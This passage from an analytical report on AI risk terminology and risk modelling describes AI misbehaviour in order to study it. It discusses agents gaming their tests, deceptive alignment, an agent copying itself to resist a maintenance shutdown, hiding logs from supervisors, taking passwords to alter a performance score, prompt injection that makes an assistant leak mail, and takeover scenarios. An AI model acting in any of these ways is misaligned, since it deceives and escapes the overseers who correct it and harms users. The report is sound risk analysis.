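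In Russell's example, a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad doubts that a modern system would make this mistake, because language models understand a good deal about morality and do not need to be given their goals as one crude instruction. He put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. He also expects broad training to make misgeneralisation less likely, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

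This is a fair objection to arguments that infer human extinction directly from the behaviour of a boat in a video game. But the GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can answer a question about tumours correctly. A model might behave differently over a long task, with access to real equipment and under pressure to get a result, just as an employee who passes an ethics test may still falsify expenses. Thorstad acknowledges that misaligned goals could be hard to detect, because researchers find current systems difficult to interpret and a system with such goals might have reasons to hide them.

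Misalignment is best classified as a property of a system relative to somebody's intentions. It becomes a hazard when the mismatch could lead to a specific harm, given what the system can do. A risk claim also requires specifying whose intentions are at issue, how large the mismatch is, how often it affects the system's behavior, and how bad the results would be.

### Deception and dangerous capabilities

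Some deception involves no plan to deceive. In one experiment, people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated claw and chose the clip in which it seemed closer to grasping a ball. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was holding the ball. This misled the evaluators but required only a reward for looking successful, so it is a case of proxy gaming, with human approval as the proxy.

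*Deceptive alignment* is more worrying. A system behaves well during testing because good results help it reach a hidden goal, which it pursues once people relax their supervision. Hendrycks compares the ability to detect a test to Volkswagen's emissions software, which switched cars to a cleaner setting while regulators were measuring them. A misaligned system with very short-term goals would have little reason to deceive people this way, because it would gain little from waiting.

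Deception is a hazard that also makes risk harder to estimate. A faulty valve doesn't work better during inspections, so a low failure rate in inspections is good evidence that the valve is sound. If an AI system may be deceptive, a low rate of bad behaviour in tests could mean either that it is safe or that it detected the tests and behaved better during them. A claim about the risk from such a system therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on how the system behaves when it detects that it is being observed, such as an examination of its internal workings.

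Dangerous capabilities are the easiest to classify. An ability to design nerve agents or break into computer networks is a hazard even if nobody uses it, but it is not evidence of a propensity to use it. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI system intelligent enough to seize control of critical infrastructure, and points out that estimating the risk also requires knowing how likely the system is to try. For misuse, the risk depends on how many people would ask for help, how often the system would give it, and whether they could then carry out the attack.

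The table gives the usual class for each term, but a particular statement can belong to a different class. If the table and the five questions give different answers, the five questions take precedence.

| Term | Usual class | What a risk claim still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | Failure mode; a hazard if people depend on what the proxy controls | Rate in real use, chance that people notice in time, who suffers and how badly |
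| Power-seeking | Hazard; a threat only if the system can have intent | Propensity in the conditions of use, how much power it could gain, what could stop it, resulting harm |
| Misalignment | Mismatch with someone's intentions; a hazard if it could lead to a nameable harm | Whose intentions, size of the mismatch, how often it affects behaviour, severity |
| Deception | Hazard; some cases are proxy gaming | Propensity when the system does not expect a test, what it conceals, resulting harm |
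| Dangerous capability | Hazard | Who has access, propensity to use the capability or help others use it, chance of success, severity |

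## When an AI system counts as a threat

An AI system that tends to seek power is a hazard, and it is also a threat if it can have intent. Whether it counts as a threat depends on what AI systems are like and on people's definitions of "threat" and "intent", which vary a good deal. The answer affects which defences make sense, because some measures that work well against accidents fail against an opponent who notices them.

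### The competing tests

The loosest test comes from computer security. Khlaaf defines a threat as an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, these mean that only the right people can read its data, nobody has tampered with it, and it works when people need it. A flood in a server room can affect availability, so it counts as a threat under this definition even if nobody intended it.

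A note on "hazard" in the DHS lexicon sets a stricter test, under which a threat is directed at something, such as a building or a network, and a hazard is not. A flood is therefore only a hazard under this note, but it is a threat under the lexicon's main entry for "threat", which includes natural occurrences. A note on "adversary" is stricter still, because it requires a threat to have both the intent and the capability to do harm, whereas an adversary may have only the intent.

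For something to count as a threat, Hendrycks and Mazeika require intent to exploit a vulnerability, while Hendrycks's later textbook requires malicious or adversarial intent. A burglar who climbs through an open window is exploiting a vulnerability, but he would probably rather not hurt anyone, so "malicious" fits him badly. He still counts under the textbook's definition because "adversarial" also covers people who merely act against somebody else's interests. The difference between the definitions matters more for AI systems, which might exploit weaknesses without any wish to harm.

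The political scientist J. David Singer proposed an older formula in 1958, in an article about the arms race:

*Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Singer was describing how one government sees another, so both factors are estimates that can be wrong. Because he multiplies them, a country with no weapons doesn't look threatening however hostile it is, and neither does a well-armed friend. The distinction between the two factors has lasted, but it is not universal. *Threats and Challenges to Homeland Security*, a handbook article, describes intent and capability as the conventional components of a terrorist threat. A glossary page from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, includes one definition of a threat that requires "motivation, intention and capability" and another, from NATO, that covers any event that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

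Multiplying capability by intent, as Singer does, helps to show whom a new tool makes more dangerous. Suppose a locksmith scores 0.9 out of 1 for the capability to break into a house and 0.01 for intent, which gives 0.009. A resentful neighbour scores 0.1 for capability and 0.9 for intent, which gives 0.09. If an AI system teaches both of them to pick locks, raising their capability to 0.95, the locksmith's product rises only to 0.0095, while the neighbour's rises to 0.855. A study of how much the system helps locksmiths would miss nearly all of the effect.

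The tests give the same result for a thief with tools and a plan, but different results for floods and for an AI agent that takes an employee's password to finish a task.

| Test | Flood in a server room | AI agent that takes a password |
|---|---|---|
| Can affect confidentiality, integrity or availability (Khlaaf) | Threat | Threat |
| Directed at a target (DHS, note on hazards) | Not a threat | Threat, because it acts on a particular account |
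| Intent to exploit a vulnerability (Hendrycks and Mazeika) | Not a threat | Threat if the agent can have intent |
| Malicious or adversarial intent (Hendrycks) | Not a threat | Threat if the agent can have intent and is working against someone |
| Capability and intent (Singer) | Not a threat | Has the capability; intent is in dispute |

This report defines a threat as a hazard that acts with intent against a target. The definition does not specify who or what can have that intent.

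### Attackers, tools and targets

"AI threat" can refer to at least three situations, which put the AI system in different roles.

In the most familiar case, a person uses an AI system to harm somebody else. For example, a fraudster might have a language model write emails to pensioners in the voice of their grandchildren. The fraudster is the threat. The model's ability to write such emails is a hazard, and would be one even if no fraudster had found it. The vulnerability is that the pensioners can't easily check who is writing, and perhaps also that a bank lets large transfers through unchecked. If the developer withdraws the model, the fraudster keeps the intent but loses some capability.

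A person can also attack the AI system itself. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) analyses such cases in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Suppose somebody hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant reads the page and forwards its user's private mail. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The attacker is the threat, and the vulnerability is that the assistant follows instructions from any source. The assets are the mail and the assistant itself. The assistant's access to the mailbox is a hazard, because the assistant could also leak the mail by accident. An attack on an AI system can also lead to an attack that uses one. For example, a thief could steal a model, strip out its safeguards and use it to defraud pensioners.

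In the disputed situation, an AI system works against people without a human attacker. For example, an agent whose job is to keep a website running might copy itself to another machine when an engineer tries to switch it off for maintenance, because the website would otherwise go down. The hazard is the agent's capability to copy itself together with its propensity to do so. The vulnerability is on the human side, such as a shared password or an engineer who trusts the agent's own status reports. If anything here is a threat, it is the agent, and its target is the engineer's ability to stop it.

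Real cases may be hard to classify as either misuse by people or misalignment, and Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the distinction. He argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will increasingly mean telling it to do something by itself, and from then on misuse looks much like misalignment. The technical work overlaps too, since checking whether a model has a hidden goal that it will act on later is similar to checking whether somebody has planted a *backdoor*, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour. Ngo suggests speaking of "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, because it often won't matter who is in charge.

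This seems right for detection but is less convincing for deterrence, because the prospect of prison may deter a fraudster but not a copy of a model. Ngo's own examples also show that an actor's identity can matter a lot. He points out that bioweapons call for different policies depending on whether terrorists or states are building them, since open access to AI models might help terrorists but might also help others defend against a state that has powerful models anyway.

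### Safety and security

Safety and security researchers both study these situations, but they disagree on how to separate the two fields. Khlaaf separates them by the direction of the harm. Safety means protecting the surroundings from the system, and security means protecting the system from its surroundings, which often include adversaries. Lin and colleagues separate them by intent, with safety covering accidents and unintended behaviour and security covering deliberate attacks. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure if a hacker can take over the steering, while a medical program with well-protected data can be unsafe because it is biased.

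Under Khlaaf's boundary, the fraudster's emails are a safety problem because the harm flows outwards from the model. They are harder to classify under Lin and colleagues' boundary. The harm is deliberate, so it isn't an accident, but if the model writes the emails when asked, nobody has attacked it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is hard to place. The International AI Safety Report includes malicious use under safety.

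Lin and colleagues use a message sent over a noisy line to show why the fields need different tools. Suppose the message is a payment of 120, and the sender attaches the sum of the digits, 3, as a check. If noise changes 120 to 170, the digits add up to 8 instead of 3, so the recipient notices. A thief who changes the payment to 720 also changes the check to 9, and the recipient notices nothing. To guard against the thief, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key known only to the sender and the recipient.

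Both boundaries class the agent that copies itself as a safety problem. Khlaaf's does so because the harm comes from the system, and Lin and colleagues' does so because it counts misaligned objectives as non-malicious failures. But if the agent can work out how the engineers check on it and act accordingly, a check designed for random errors won't be enough, and the engineers will also need some of the methods of security.

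### Whether an AI system can have intent

Some argue that such a system should count as an adversary whatever its inner life. Someone playing a chess program does best to expect its strongest reply, whether or not the program wants to win. *Rogue AIs* calls power-seeking systems adversarial for much the same reason.

DHS defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective", but adds that in estimates of terrorism it often refers to the likelihood that an adversary will choose a particular course of action. Testers can measure that likelihood for an AI system like any other propensity. However, likelihood alone is not enough to establish intent, because a worn valve also has a likelihood of leaking and has no intent.

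Some accounts of AI agents include planning or pursuing goals, which the valve cannot do. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, reports two such accounts. Carlsmith uses *agentic planning* to mean making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Ngo distinguishes systems that follow heuristics, going straight from a situation to an action, from systems that pursue goals by representing possible outcomes, evaluating them and choosing actions that lead to the ones they rate highly. Neither account mentions consciousness or malice.

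*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) formally defines intention for artificial agents. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is one of its reasons for choosing an action. A tester can check for this by arranging for the outcome to happen whatever the agent does. If the agent then no longer takes the action, the outcome was a reason for it.

Suppose an agent deletes its activity log in 60 out of 100 runs. It may be freeing disk space or hiding the log from its supervisors, and a single deletion is compatible with both explanations. If it deletes the log in only 2 of 100 runs when it has plenty of disk space, it was probably freeing space. If it still deletes the log in about 60 runs when it has plenty of space, but in only 3 when it knows that its supervisors can't see the log anyway, it was probably hiding something.

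Critics object that people who speak of intent are reading human motives into test behaviour. Language models learn from human writing, including fiction about rogue machines, so a model can write as if it were scheming without having a plan. The tester may also have steered the model toward the behaviour. If a model is told to pursue its goal at all costs and the only interesting file it finds contains an engineer's password, its use of the password reveals less about the model than it seems to. The functional definitions of intent are also easy to satisfy. By those definitions, even a thermostat arguably intends to warm the room, since it leaves the boiler off when the sun has already warmed the room.

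Investigators who focus on an AI system's motives would also probably pay less attention to the people who designed it. Khlaaf argues that security threat modelling is not suited to measuring the harms a system poses, because its purpose is to protect the system from the outside world. She prefers a safety assessment, which can include threats as one type of hazard. For the agent that copies itself, assessors would ask why its developers gave it an objective under which a maintenance break counted as a failure, and why it had permission to copy itself.

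The sceptics are right to demand strong evidence. An alarming transcript does not establish intent, even in the functional sense, and researchers dispute how well particular demonstrations of scheming support it. But the objection doesn't show that no AI system could meet the standard. The thermostat passes an easy version of the test but fails a harder one, because if somebody cuts the wire to the boiler, it keeps sending the same signal. An agent that loses network access, then tries a colleague's login, then asks another program to send the file is trying different ways to reach the same outcome, which a thermostat can't do. The more obstacles the agent gets around, especially ones its testers didn't plan, the less it matters whether "intent" is exactly the right word.

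In this report, an AI system counts as a threat if it pursues an outcome that harms or overrides somebody and finds new ways to reach that outcome when people block the old ones. This definition describes how the system behaves and does not imply that the system hates anyone or that its developers are any less responsible for it.

A source of harm can adapt to a defence without intending to. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the resistant ones survive. Similarly, if developers penalise one method of gaming a score, further training may produce another, even if the finished model never reacts to defences. DHS limits its category of "adaptive risk" to people who change their behaviour in response to countermeasures. That is too narrow, because forecasters mainly need to know whether the source of harm will change when the defence does.

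### How an adversary changes the calculation

A flood does not respond to a levee, but an attacker may go and look for a lower wall.

A common formula for terrorism risk, *Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence*, does not account for how defenses can change the chance of an attack. Threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the resulting damage. DHS works through a similar calculation for a building. It assumes a 5% chance that somebody attempts an attack, a 10% chance that the guards fail to stop it and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.15%. If the owner buys equipment that fails only 3% of the time, the chance falls to 0.015%, provided that the chance of an attempt remains 5%.

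An invented example with two hospitals shows what can happen when it doesn't. Each year, a criminal gang attacks one of them with *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. An attack on North hospital succeeds 50% of the time, and a successful one harms ten patients. An attack on South succeeds 40% of the time, and a successful one harms twenty, because South has the only trauma unit in the region. The gang would get the same ransom from either, so it tries to attack whichever is easier to break into, and it chooses correctly 80% of the time.

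With no new defences, North is the easier target. The expected harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 patients a year at North and 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 1.6 at South, or 5.6 in total. The health authority can afford one of three measures. It can cut the success rate at North to 10%, cut it at South to 10%, or split the money between them to cut it to 30% at North and 20% at South.

| Measure | Patients harmed a year if the gang's choices stay fixed | Patients harmed a year once the gang responds |
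|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Protect North | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Protect South | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Protect both, less well | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Once North is well protected, South is the easier target, and the probability of an attack on South rises from 20% to 80%. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 at North and 0.8 × 0.4 × 20 = 6.4 at South, which is worse in total than if the authority had done nothing. Protecting North looks best if the authority treats the probabilities of attack as fixed. The middle column would be right if the danger were flooding, with the same probabilities, and a levee at one town didn't affect the other.

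The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula on these grounds in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), arguing that such methods can undermine the allocation of money for protecting American infrastructure. One reason is that the formula treats its terms as separate when they are correlated. In the example, threat depends on vulnerability because the gang prefers the weaker hospital, and this is enough to reverse the ranking. Cox recommended two-level models instead, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. In these models, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best after that response. The right-hand column of the table is a small version of this.

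The formula has defenders, at least as a way to organise an analysis. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. That function need not be a simple product, and the three terms can depend on one another. Even the product gives the right answer for the hospitals if the authority re-estimates the threat for each measure. The National Academies also cited Cox's paper for the warning that pitfalls in risk analysis can be minor or can invalidate the results.

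The more easily the attacker can move, the more serious the pitfall is. DHS calls this *threat shifting* and lists four forms: an attacker can wait, pick another target, bring more resources or change methods. Each has drawbacks for the attacker, so a defence that only displaces an attack can still be worth having. Suppose the gang has studied only North's computers and gives up on half of the attacks it would have shifted to South. The probability of an attack on South then rises from 20% to 50% instead of 80%, and protecting North leaves an expected harm of 4.2 patients a year, still better than 5.6.

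The same reasoning applies to people who misuse AI systems. If a developer blocks the 50 phrasings that made up 90% of last month's fraudulent requests, fraud will probably fall by less than 90%, because some fraudsters will reword their requests and others will turn to another company's model. A few may give up, and how many depends on how much trouble the change causes them. Similarly, the effect of blocking one route for an AI system that works against people depends on whether the system has another that is just as easy.

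### What "threat model" means

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and which weaknesses they could use. In AI safety, the phrase often means only an account of how harm could come about, with no attacker in the usual sense. *Threat Model Literature Review* uses it for accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. It often divides these accounts into a *development model* of how people come to build the system and a *risk model* of how the system then causes the catastrophe.

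Ajeya Cotra's account, one of those in the survey, has a development model with three assumptions: AI companies race to train powerful models, a training method that relies on human feedback keeps working as the models become more capable, and the companies take only the most basic precautions against a takeover. In the risk model, a system called Alex becomes a skilled planner, learns how its training works, behaves well while people are in control and seeks power once their control slips. According to the survey, Cotra makes a strong case under "pessimistic (but not implausible) assumptions".

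In this report's terms, an account like this describes a hazard and how it could lead to harm. It becomes a risk claim only when somebody says how likely the assumptions are and how likely each step is if they hold. Most of the accounts in the survey aren't meant to establish those likelihoods, and the survey evaluates them by how well they help researchers find and choose projects. A researcher who writes "our threat model is deceptive alignment" is therefore identifying the mechanism the work addresses without claiming that it is probable.

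"Red teaming" has changed meaning in a similar way. Khlaaf explains that in computer security it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. A company can therefore report red teaming in the AI sense without having tested whether its staff would notice an intruder.

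## From a hazard to a risk estimate

To get from a hazard to a risk estimate, an analyst has to name a harm, explain how the hazard would cause it, and work out how likely and how severe it would be. The simplest formula, which Hendrycks calls the classic risk equation, multiplies probability by severity:

*Risk(hazard) = P(hazard) × severity(hazard)*

*P(hazard)* is the probability that the hazard leads to an accident. Most systems have several hazards, so the total risk is a sum:

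*Risk = Σₕ P(h) × severity(h)*

The Σ means the analyst multiplies the two numbers for each hazard *h* and adds up the results. Suppose a delivery firm thinks each van has a 1% chance a year of a $50,000 crash from worn brakes and a 2% chance a year of a $20,000 crash from ice. The risk is $500 plus $400, or $900 per van per year.

A longer version, the disaster risk equation, separates out exposure and vulnerability:

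*Risk = Σₕ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)*

*P(h)* is narrower here, because it assumes that somebody has already come into contact with the hazard. A common extension divides the result by the *ability to cope*, which is the capacity to recover afterwards. Someone who breaks a hip on a wet floor will probably recover sooner with a good hospital nearby. Hendrycks and Mazeika combine severity and prevalence under "Hazard" and write the extended version as:

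*Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope*

The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick took a different approach in 1981. They defined risk as a set of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence:

*R = { ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩ }*

Here *sᵢ* is a scenario, *pᵢ* is how likely it is, and *xᵢ* is what happens if it occurs. An analyst can multiply each *p* by its *x* and add up the results, but this total omits information contained in the set. A 1% daily chance of losing $10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 daily chance of losing $10 million both give an expected loss of $100 a day. A small company could survive the first loss but perhaps not the second.

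### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software, and the agent sometimes games its tests. Instead of fixing a fault, for example, it edits the test so that the faulty code passes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The first step is to define the harm, which here is the money the company loses when faulty code reaches its customers. Harm to the customers themselves would need a separate estimate. For much larger harms, a law may supply the definition. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risks as ones that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That sets a minimum severity, but "could plausibly contribute" does not give a probability.

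The next step is to write the scenario, in which the agent games a test, the reviewer misses it, the code goes live, and its failure costs money. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls this the foundational step because it identifies how a hazard could lead to a harm. The scenario also shows which numbers the company needs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately. Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts then tend to quantify whatever they have data on. The company might measure precisely how often the agent games tests, because that is easy, and never find out how often its reviewers miss it.

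The company then estimates how often the hazard arises. The agent games its tests in 2% of runs. Engineers sometimes express such a rate as *nines of reliability*:

*k = −log₁₀(1 − p)*

where *p* is the probability that a run goes well. A 98% reliable agent has about 1.7 nines, and cutting the gaming from 2% to 0.2% would add one more. Hendrycks points out that this measures only probability. A chess program and a self-driving car can both have three nines, but the car's mistakes are much more dangerous.

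Exposure is the number of runs, which is 1,000 a day, so the agent games about 20 of them. Vulnerability depends on what happens next. Reviewers miss 5% of the gamed runs, or one a day, and 1% of the missed ones cause a loss. The severity is $10,000 per loss. Multiplying everything together gives the expected loss:

*1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 a day*

Now suppose the company expands to 10,000 runs a day and stops reviewing the code.

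| | 1,000 runs with review | 10,000 runs without review |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs a day | 20 | 200 |
| Gamed runs that nobody catches | 1 | 200 |
| Expected number of losses a day | 0.01 | 2 |
| Expected loss a day | $100 | $20,000 |

The expected loss is 200 times as high, although the agent still games 2% of its runs. The increase in runs accounts for a factor of 10, and the lack of review accounts for a factor of 20. A researcher who tested only the agent would get the same result before and after the change.

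The table may be wrong to assume that the runs reviewers used to catch are just as dangerous as the ones they missed. Suppose only one gamed run in ten is subtle, reviewers miss half of the subtle ones and catch all the others, and only subtle ones cause losses. With review, the expected loss is still $100 a day. Without it, 20 of the 200 gamed runs are subtle, 1% of those cause a loss, and the expected loss is $2,000 a day instead of $20,000. Each probability in the chain therefore has to be estimated for the cases that reach that step.

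The 2% rate may not carry over to new work either. Khlaaf argues that methods for assessing hardware are poorly suited to AI systems because they assume that failures are random. Bolts may break at a fairly steady rate, but software fails because of particular flaws in its design. The agent might game 40% of the tasks that come with an impossible test and none of the others. If one task in 20 has an impossible test, the overall rate is 2%. If the company moves the agent to an old, badly documented program where half the tasks have impossible tests, the rate rises to 20% without any change to the agent.

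The last step is to state the uncertainty. Suppose the company thinks the agent games between 1% and 4% of runs, reviewers miss between 2% and 10% of those, and between 0.5% and 2% of the missed ones cause a loss. With the original 1,000 runs, the lowest values give $10 a day and the highest give $800. None of the inputs is off by more than a factor of 2.5, but the top of the range is 80 times the bottom. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at once, unless something pushes them all in the same direction. Analysts therefore often use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how the results spread out.

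### Where the formulas fail

The multiplication works for the coding agent because each factor is a count, a proportion or an amount of money. Hendrycks and Mazeika, however, call their general formula "notional" and explain that the "×" only indicates that the factors interact. Hendrycks likewise says that the four-factor equation is meant to show that raising any factor raises the risk, not to be mathematically rigorous.

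Problems start when someone puts scores into a notional formula and treats the result as a measurement. For example, a company might rate exposure from 1 to 5, with 1,000 runs a day scored as 3 and 10,000 as 4. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 runs would raise its risk score by a third but make the expected loss ten times as high. The scores may still remind staff to consider exposure, but staff can't use them to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

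#### Putting one fact in two factors

The factors also overlap, as Hendrycks's volcano and wet floor examples showed. An analyst can count the absence of people under severity or exposure, but not both.

Suppose a volcano has a 1% chance of erupting each year, and an eruption would kill 100 of the 200 people who live below it if they were all home. If the village is empty for half the year, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 100 × 0.5, or 0.5 a year. Another analyst might put the severity at 50 deaths, having already averaged over the months when the village is empty. The formula doesn't show whether the severity figure already accounts for exposure, so a colleague might multiply by 0.5 again and get 0.25 deaths a year, half the correct estimate.

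AI systems are at least as hard to divide up. In the worked example, code review counts as part of vulnerability because it affects what happens after the agent games a test, but Hendrycks puts the monitoring of proxy gaming under exposure.

#### Counting one loss under two hazards

Adding up the expected losses from different hazards can count the same loss twice when the hazards are steps in the same scenario. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and its developers reward it for a high performance score. The agent gets an administrator's password, changes the score, and accidentally breaks the billing system in the process, costing the company $1 million. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. An assessor who lists proxy gaming and power-seeking as separate hazards could enter $10,000 for each and report $20,000.

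Hendrycks at one point says that analysts can add the estimates for each *independent* hazard, which excludes connected hazards. But expected losses add up correctly even when hazards are connected, as long as the assessor counts each loss only once. The simplest way to do that is to add up scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick's set allows, and to make sure that no two scenarios describe the same event.

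Probabilities need more care. Suppose an attacker has two ways into a network, each works 60% of the time, and one success is enough. Adding the probabilities gives an impossible 120%. If the two are independent, the right formula is:

*P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)*

which gives 84%. The same applies to existential risk, because humanity can go extinct only once. When the probabilities are very small, the correction hardly matters. But if somebody thinks AI, pandemics and nuclear war each have a sizeable chance of ending civilisation, the combined chance is lower than the sum.

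#### Dividing by zero

Dividing by the ability to cope causes a worse problem. Nobody recovers from extinction, so the ability to cope with it is zero, and dividing by zero is undefined. But Hendrycks says the equation would make such a risk "astronomically large or infinite", and Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "limitlessly great".

If the risk is infinite, the probability no longer matters. A hazard with a one in ten chance of causing extinction this century gets the same score as one with a one in a trillion chance. A safeguard that made extinction a thousand times less likely would appear to achieve nothing, because infinity divided by a thousand is still infinity. An analyst would only have to show that a hazard *could* cause extinction to give it the highest possible risk, which is the confusion between hazard and risk that the formula was supposed to prevent.

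It also conflicts with the rest of the textbook. Hendrycks argues that zero risk is unrealistic and suggests aiming for a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. He would call a risk that small negligible, but the equation would still make it infinite. Nines of reliability fit his aim much better. In a simple model where a catastrophe is equally likely at any time, adding a nine makes the catastrophe ten times less likely and multiplies civilisation's expected lifespan by ten.

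A defender of the equation could reply that it is only notional and that dividing by zero is a vivid way to say that some losses are permanent. That point is reasonable, but analysts can make it without the division by counting permanence as part of severity. If extinction means about 8 billion deaths, a one in a million chance of it means 8,000 expected deaths and a one in ten chance means 800 million. Many philosophers would also count the loss of future generations, which could make the severity far larger, but the probability still affects the risk as long as the severity is finite.

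### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

Few writers have gone through all the steps for an existential risk, but Carlsmith did in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke one scenario into six premises and estimated how likely each would be if the earlier ones were true, rather than applying a risk equation.

The systems he has in mind have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what they would gain from having power over people. The table gives his estimates for 2070, with a running product in the last column.

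| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
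| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The premises correspond fairly well to the steps for the coding agent. The first three concern whether the hazard arises. The fourth is mostly about exposure, since it requires people to deploy the systems in conditions where they misbehave. The fifth concerns humanity's vulnerability, and the sixth how bad the outcome would be.

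Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without any one system that plans. He puts the third at only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but only if it had a particular pattern of incentives and nobody noticed. For the fourth, he expects smaller failures to serve as "warning shots", so $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would mean that people had not responded to them well enough.

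The running product also gives, on his numbers, about a 14% chance that power-seeking systems do $1 trillion of damage by 2070, whether or not humanity regains control. Someone confident that people would regain control could reject the headline figure of 5% and still have reason to worry about the 14%.

Carlsmith describes his figures as subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

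In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note gives no new values for the individual premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Doubling the third premise to 80% would be enough on its own, and would mean that he had become much more pessimistic about alignment. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would also be enough, but would mean that he had become a little more pessimistic about nearly everything.

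#### Objections to multiplying long chains

One objection is that a long chain of premises tends to produce a low probability whatever its subject. People hesitate to give any claim a probability of 99%, so each extra premise lowers the product. Ten premises at 90% each come to 35%, and twenty come to 12%. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it the "multiple stage fallacy".

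It is also hard to imagine a world where the earlier premises are true. To estimate the probability of the fifth premise, readers have to picture a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, alignment has turned out to be difficult, people have ignored or mishandled the warnings, and companies are using the systems anyway. Readers who instead think about how today's governments would respond to today's systems will probably put the chance of losing control too low.

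A catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. If the estimates for the individual premises are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of such a catastrophe.

These objections all suggest the 5% is too low, but Carlsmith also gives reasons to suspect it is too high. The scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that he does too.

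Using fewer premises would not necessarily help, because a single broad claim can hide several conditions that all have to hold. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and deliberately made them consistent. A better check would have different people estimate the short and long versions without seeing each other's answers.

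Multiplication is still the right operation if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, because the product is then the probability that all six are true. The objections are about whether people can supply such probabilities, and a 400-fold range suggests that they can't do so precisely. Even so, the chain is more useful than a bare "5%", because a critic can accept five of the numbers and dispute the sixth. At least the first two numbers need updating, because Carlsmith estimated them before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 existed.

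### Newer quantitative methods

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they needed to estimate the chance of accidents that had hardly ever happened. Jackson and colleagues trace the modern approach, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used *fault trees*, which start with a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and *event trees*, which start with a failure and work forwards through what might happen next. Engineers could estimate how often a pump or valve failed and combine these figures to estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged.

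*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to apply the method to general-purpose AI systems. The main obstacle is that nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, as engineers can with a system of pumps and valves. An AI system can also fail in new ways, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers never thought of. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

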